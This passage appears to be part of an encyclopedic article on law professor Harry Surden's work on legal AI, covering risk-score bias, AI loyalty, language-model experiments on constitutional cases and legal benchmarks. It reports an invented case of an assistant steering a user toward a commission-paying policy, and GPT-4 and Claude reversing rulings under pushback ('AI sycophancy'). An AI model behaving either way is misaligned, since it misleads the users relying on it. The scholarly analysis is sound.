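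In *Values Embedded in Legal Artificial Intelligence*, Surden (2022) argued that a technology can promote some social values at the expense of others even if nobody intended it to. He borrowed an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which New York planners of the 1930s built highway overpasses too low for buses, keeping out poorer people who had no cars. Surden warned that the story may be apocryphal. His own example, the court records from his 2007 privacy essay, is better supported, because putting them online exposed the people named in them whatever the purpose of the change.

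People who design software to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending decide which data to use, how much weight to give each part, how to analyze the data and how to test the result. They also decide what to emphasize in the report for the judge. Each decision can affect who gets a high score, but the judge sees only the finished report.

Using arrest records as data, for example, looks like a technical choice. In a hypothetical case, two neighborhoods each have 1,000 residents with criminal records, 100 of whom commit another offense within two years. Police patrol the first neighborhood more heavily, so they arrest 60 of the 100 reoffenders there but only 30 of the 100 in the second.

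| | First neighborhood | Second neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| People whom police arrest again | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

A program that learns from the arrests will treat people in the first neighborhood as twice as risky, although the true rates are the same. This will happen even if nobody writes a biased rule, as long as the designers treat arrests as a measure of offenses. If they then test the program against later arrests, it will appear accurate, because the same patrols will have produced the test data.

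Surden thought people were likely to overlook such problems because a computer's output looks objective, whereas they know that a judge can be prejudiced. In the 2019 overview, he gave the example of a report that puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 80.2%. The decimal place suggests a precision that the model may not have. Even if the figure is right, about two in ten such defendants will not reoffend. Some models also produce results that not even their programmers can explain, although the law expects officials to give reasons, especially when they take away someone's liberty.

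Hand-written rules also contain choices, because translating a law into code requires picking one reading of it, even where a court might reasonably pick another. Employees of Intuit decide how to interpret the tax code for TurboTax, and millions of users adopt those interpretations, usually without knowing it. This complicates Surden's use of tax software in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* as an example of law predictable enough to automate. The outcome may be predictable partly because so many people rely on the same company's reading.

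The article also extends Surden's early idea that the difficulty of doing something can protect people from it. Machine learning makes it easy to infer private facts, such as a person's sexual orientation, from public data. It can also find proxies for facts the law forbids officials to consider. A program that never receives a defendant's race may still use a zip code that is closely related to race.

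Surden acknowledged a serious objection to this approach. Engineers usually have ordinary reasons for a design, such as cost or ease of use, so a critic can fairly ask whether the design embodies any value at all. He answered that an unintended effect can matter as much as an intended one. This answer is convincing when someone can measure the effect, as in the arrest example, but less so when the evidence is an anecdote, as in the bridge example.

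Human judges have biases too, and Surden noted that machine learning may help to reveal them. He also saw promise in research on fairer and more understandable models, though little of it had reached the systems used in law. But he warned that a technical fix could give the false impression that the underlying social problem had been solved. In the arrest example, a better formula would not change where the police patrol.

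Devins, Felin and colleagues raised broader doubts about basing legal decisions on past data. In *The Law and Big Data*, they criticized a trend toward "personalized law", which uses such data to fit legal rules to individuals. Surden more modestly recommended that designers of legal systems look for hidden value choices and follow the research on reducing bias.

### AI Loyalty

Designers also choose whose interests a system serves. Surden had addressed this in "AI Loyalty" (2020), written with the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the entrepreneur Gaia Dempsey and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner. People generally assume that their doctor, lawyer or financial adviser is acting for them. They may assume the same of an AI assistant, even though the company that built it can profit from steering them away from what is best for them.

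The four authors called an AI system loyal to the extent that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, discloses any that remain and puts the user's interests first. In an invented example, a homeowner asks an AI assistant to find insurance, and two policies offer the same cover. One costs $900 a year and pays the assistant's owner nothing, while the other costs $1,050 and pays the owner a $100 commission. A loyal assistant recommends the first. Recommending the second and disclosing the commission is more honest than hiding it, but the homeowner still pays $150 a year more for the same cover.

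Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and Reiner wanted developers to consider loyalty from the design stage, along with values such as fairness and privacy. They discussed ways to encourage it, from market competition to strong regulation, and thought loyal products could have a commercial advantage. But competition will reward loyalty only if customers can recognize it, and the homeowner in the example may never hear of the $900 policy. An outside tester who sent the assistant hundreds of similar requests would be more likely to notice a preference for policies that pay commission.

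Loyalty to the user is also a limited safeguard in law. A human lawyer owes duties to the court as well as to the client and may not help the client destroy evidence, so an AI legal adviser would need similar restrictions. With reoffending scores, the user is the judge, and a system could serve the judge faithfully and still treat the defendant unfairly.

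## Large language models and new posts, 2023–2026

In a July 2025 interview with CU Boulder, Surden said he had studied AI for about 20 years and had been "somewhat disappointed" for 17 of them. AI systems in those years did well at narrow tasks but were far from the thinking machines people imagined. He called large language models "absolutely revolutionary" because they could process ordinary language and solve fairly complex problems. But he did not believe they were thinking or conscious. He described them as "simulation machines" that reproduce variants of patterns from billions of pages of text and from video.

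This fits his 2014 argument that a program can do useful legal work without reasoning like a person, but his estimate of how much legal work such a program could do had changed.

### How a language model produces a legal answer

Surden gave his main explanation of the technology in *ChatGPT, AI Large Language Models, and Law* (2024), an essay for a November 2023 symposium at Fordham University. He wrote that AI had made improvements in one year that most researchers had expected to take five years or more, and admitted that the speed had surprised him too.

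Surden illustrated the change with a contract clause that puts an agreement under California law. Earlier software could label it a "governing law" clause because lawyers had labeled many similar clauses in its training data. That software would probably have produced nonsense if a user had asked what the clause meant for the parties, but ChatGPT could explain it.

A language model writes its answer one word at a time. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model calculates a probability for each of the more than 50,000 words in its vocabulary and picks a likely one, such as "Paris". It then adds that word and repeats the calculation, using both the question and the answer so far. The choice of word involves some chance, so the same question might next time produce an answer that begins with "The".

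The model learns these probabilities from a huge collection of documents. That alone produces fluent text but not reliable answers, so OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on thousands of questions that contractors had carefully answered. People also compared answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used their ratings to train the model to give the kind of answer people preferred.

Surden bases his practical advice on the fact that earlier text affects the probability of the words a language model produces next. A lawyer with a copyright question will usually get a better answer by first pasting in the relevant pages of a treatise. Some legal research services now find and add such material automatically, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It can also help to ask the model to list the relevant facts before it reaches a conclusion.

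Surden warned that models still invented cases and made reasoning errors, and that lawyers could expose client secrets by typing them into consumer services. He compared GPT-4's work to a diligent but inexperienced law student intern's first draft, which a lawyer must check thoroughly before using.

Surden made one technical slip in the essay when he wrote that raising the length of text a model can read from 8,000 to 9,000 words would take about a million times more computation. In the standard design, the model compares every word with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. It would rise from 64 million to 81 million, or about 27%. Longer documents were therefore much less of an obstacle than his figure suggests, though he did expect the limit to ease.

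In an April 2024 keynote at Colorado, published as *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, Surden showed GPT-4 answering questions about a home insurance policy and citing the relevant provisions. In 2012 he had proposed recording contract terms as data, partly because software could not understand English. Language models largely remove that reason, but a program with fixed rules still has the advantage of applying the same terms the same way every time.

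### Asking two models to decide constitutional cases

Surden also used the keynote to show that two good models can give conflicting answers to a legal question. The Third Amendment forbids quartering soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. Surden asked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude whether the governor of Colorado could stay in his house under the amendment. GPT-4 answered that the amendment did not apply because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered that it covered all government officials. Surden called this the "first AI circuit split", after the term for a disagreement between federal appeals courts.

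In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), he and Andrew Coan, a constitutional law scholar at the University of Arizona, tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on harder questions, taken from two recent Supreme Court cases. One was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, are unconstitutional. The other was whether the Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions.

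Each prompt told the model to act as a Supreme Court justice and write a three-page opinion, beginning with a clear yes or no, on the law as it stood on June 1, 2022. That was shortly before the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Coan and Surden used four versions of the prompt:

- The first named no method of interpretation.
- The second asked for the liberal "living constitutionalism" of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, who let constitutional principles develop with society.
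- The third asked for originalism, which follows what the words meant to the public at the time of their adoption.
- The fourth asked for originalism too, but added that the original meaning is often unclear. If fewer than 75% of the public at the time would have recognized a particular meaning, the model could consider precedent, moral reasoning and other factors.

The two models gave the same answers throughout:

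| Method in the prompt | Are all pre-viability bans unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes (but see below) |

The last answer is uncertain because Coan and Surden record it as "Yes" in their table but write in the text that both models followed precedent on both questions, which would make it "No". If the table is right, the longer description changed only the abortion answer.

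The models' originalist answer on affirmative action surprised Coan and Surden, who described a fairly strong academic consensus that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment permits affirmative action. They suggested that the models had learned from their training data to associate originalism with political conservatism.

Coan and Surden then presented standard counterarguments to each answer. For instance, they responded to the models' finding that the abortion bans were unconstitutional by pointing out that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that most states banned it when the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted. Both models reversed their answers in every case. Coan and Surden attributed this to "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

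### The law of conservation of judgment

Coan and Surden argued that a judge cannot avoid value choices by giving a case to a language model. Somebody still has to choose the model, the method of interpretation and the wording of the question, and the model's training influences whatever those choices leave open. Coan and Surden called this the "law of conservation of judgment", under which a value choice removed from one stage of a decision reappears at another. Surden had made a similar point about risk scores and tax software in 2022, but value choices are easier to miss with a chatbot. A judge who received only GPT-4's answer on the Third Amendment might not notice that reading "soldier" literally was a choice.

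The experiment supports part of this argument. Two prompts describing originalism produced opposite answers on abortion, so a judge who simply asked for "originalism" would have chosen between the two descriptions without knowing it. This result is more revealing than the difference between the originalist answers and those from a model told to follow Justice Brennan, which was to be expected.

The reversals are weaker evidence. In the abortion example, Coan and Surden gave the model arguments for only one side and told it to "rewrite your decision", which a model could interpret as an instruction to change the answer. They could have tested this by also trying weak arguments or by supplying both sides' briefs. They acknowledged that the simulation was "not a robust experiment" and that a better one would run hundreds or thousands of queries. The models they used also date from early 2024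 or before, and newer ones may be less likely to change an answer in response to arguments.

Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same question, people would still have to decide which model to use and what to ask it. So the "law" depends mainly on an argument about the nature of constitutional cases, and better technology would not refute that argument. The law is less convincing if "conservation" means that the amount of judgment stays the same. If a court system used one model and one published prompt for all its routine cases, whoever wrote the prompt would still have made value choices, but hundreds of judges would no longer make them separately, and the public could read and criticize the prompt.

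Andrew Woods is among the scholars who are more optimistic about machines in law. Coan and Surden cited his argument that much of the fear of algorithms comes from failing to compare them with people, who often perform far worse. They agreed that the choice between machines and people should rest on that comparison. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), a shorter version they wrote with Claude's help, they recommended language models for research, drafting and testing a judge's reasoning. They thought models might eventually help with routine constitutional questions too, under careful oversight.

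### The law professors' study

A stronger challenge comes from evidence that lawyers share standards of good judgment and that a model can meet them. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, tested this with 16 contracts professors from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Some were about a case or a rule, while others required students to apply the law to invented facts or discuss policy.

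The professors wrote short answers, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the course textbook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They also marked 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder learning, compared with 12% of the professors' answers.

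The preference for AI was nearly as strong for hypothetical cases as for questions about existing cases and statutes. When several professors judged the same pair of answers, they agreed more often than a general liking for AI answers would explain, and they agreed most on policy questions. This suggests that quality in law is not only a matter of taste, even where there is no single right answer. But professors can agree that an answer explains a dispute well without agreeing on who should win. Coan and Surden's argument is about that decision, which a judge has to make but a tutor can avoid by setting out both sides.

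The study also complicates Surden's advice about adding documents. The professors preferred plain Gemini to NotebookLM in most direct comparisons, even on questions that the textbook answered. Salinas and colleagues suggested that Gemini may already have been trained on the material, or that the useful passages may have been hard to find in a whole textbook. Adding only a few relevant pages, as Surden recommended, may still work better than adding the whole book.

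In July 2025, Surden said that leading models were reasonably accurate on basic legal problems but "still not great" on complex ones that depend on a lawyer's intuition and experience. The professors' study used models from August 2025 and mostly supports his view of basic problems. It did not test his view of complex ones, because nobody had to question a client, search a large file or plan a lawsuit. It also measured which answers professors preferred, not whether students learned more from them. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and professors from leading law schools were overrepresented.

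More recently, the company micro1 tested models on complex work with *LegalReasonBench*, a set of long, realistic legal matters. In its original round, the best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, scored just over 50%, and no model met every criterion on any matter. These models are much newer than the ones Surden was discussing, so the difference he saw between basic and complex work has persisted.

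Surden told CU Boulder that his research aimed to measure how well AI models reason about legal scenarios. He does not appear to have published any results yet. Such a measure would be useful to regulators as well as lawyers. *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law* (Finck, 2026) argues that the field still has no benchmark for doctrinal legal reasoning, the task of working out from legal sources what the law requires. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate accuracy" from high-risk AI used by courts, but in Finck's view this requirement can have no practical content without such a benchmark.

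### Students and people without lawyers

Surden advises students to use AI to support their learning, not to do the work for them. A student still confused after reading a case can ask a model to explain the difficult part, but asking for a summary instead of reading the case means missing the practice. The professors' study somewhat supports asking for explanations, since its questions were similar to those a confused student would ask. However, Salinas and colleagues also cite research in which people remembered slightly less from AI summaries than from ordinary web searches.

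Surden's argument about access to justice starts from the fact that Americans have no right to a lawyer in most civil matters, including disputes over housing, wages and family life. He said that about 80% of people with a civil legal problem cannot afford or find a lawyer. Without an AI answer, even an imperfect one, they may get no advice.

But these people are also the least able to spot a mistake. Surden treats ChatGPT's answers as background information that is probably reliable about 90% of the time, and he double-checks them. The 90% figure is his impression, not a measured rate, but it illustrates how errors can add up. If a tenant needs correct answers to five questions, and each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

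Surden often compares answers from two or three models. When the answers differ, as they did on the Third Amendment, the comparison can reveal a problem. Matching answers can still be wrong, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. In the affirmative-action test, both models gave an originalist answer that Coan and Surden thought most scholars would reject.

A person without a lawyer may also not know which facts matter. A tenant might ask whether a landlord can raise the rent but not mention a court notice that has to be answered by Friday. A model could answer the rent question perfectly, and the tenant could still lose the case by missing the deadline. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), Lou and a co-author called for rethinking legal benchmarks to account for people who represent themselves.

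### When to regulate AI

Surden told CU Boulder that lawmakers should be cautious about regulating AI too early. He preferred continual monitoring to rules based on predictions of problems that might never arise.

Surden had already expressed distrust of long-range forecasts in his 2019 overview, and in the 2024 keynote he told his audience to be especially skeptical of predictions beyond two or three years, including his own. He returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Using Artificial Intelligence Well*, a keynote on why detailed technology predictions tend to be unreliable and how to think about AI and jobs. It appears to be his most recent public work.

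Colorado's experience gives his caution some support. The state passed a broad AI consumer protection law in 2024. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Colorado Chamber, a business group, criticizes the law's vague language for leaving companies unsure whether it applied to them. It also cites an estimate that the law put 30,000 jobs at risk. Businesses have an interest in lighter regulation, so the complaint about vagueness is better evidence than the estimate, because anyone can check it against the law's text.

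The case for acting sooner is that some of the harm has already happened. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, blamed AI for suicides, arrests of innocent people and racial discrimination. She doubted that either government or lawsuits could solve the problem alone, and proposed requiring engineers to have a license before building commercial AI products. In November 2026, scholars at a Harvard Law School forum discussed how government should respond to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, Harvard Law Today, 2026).

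Surden's objection to regulating imagined problems does not apply to harms like these. In his 2007 privacy essay, he argued that a new technology can abruptly remove a protection people had taken for granted, which is also a reason not to wait too long. Monitoring may itself require legislation, because companies don't always have a reason to report their failures. A law requiring them to report serious incidents would be consistent with his approach and would give lawmakers better evidence for any later restrictions.

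### Posts since 2023

In April 2023, the University of Colorado Law School made Surden interim executive director of Silicon Flatirons until Brad Bernthal took over that summer, according to Colorado Law's *Harry Surden to Serve as Interim Executive Director of Silicon Flatirons*. Later that month, Stanford CodeX Center (2023) announced his appointment as non-resident associate director. He kept his full-time professorship in Colorado and did not join Stanford's law faculty.

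He is also faculty director of the Silicon Flatirons Artificial Intelligence Initiative. He used that title in the published version of his April 2024 keynote, but he revised the text after the talk, so it does not establish exactly when he started. In October 2025, Colorado Law announced his appointment as Hatfield Professor of Law. Surden said the title was especially meaningful because of its connection to the career of Dale Hatfield, a pioneer in telecommunications and technology policy.

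Surden's current title at CodeX appears to be associate director, though Stanford's websites differ. His Stanford Law School biography for a 2026 conference lists him as associate director, the title he also used in his March 2026 keynote. The CodeX staff list had him as an affiliate in July 2026, but it also did in 2024, so that listing does not indicate a recent change.
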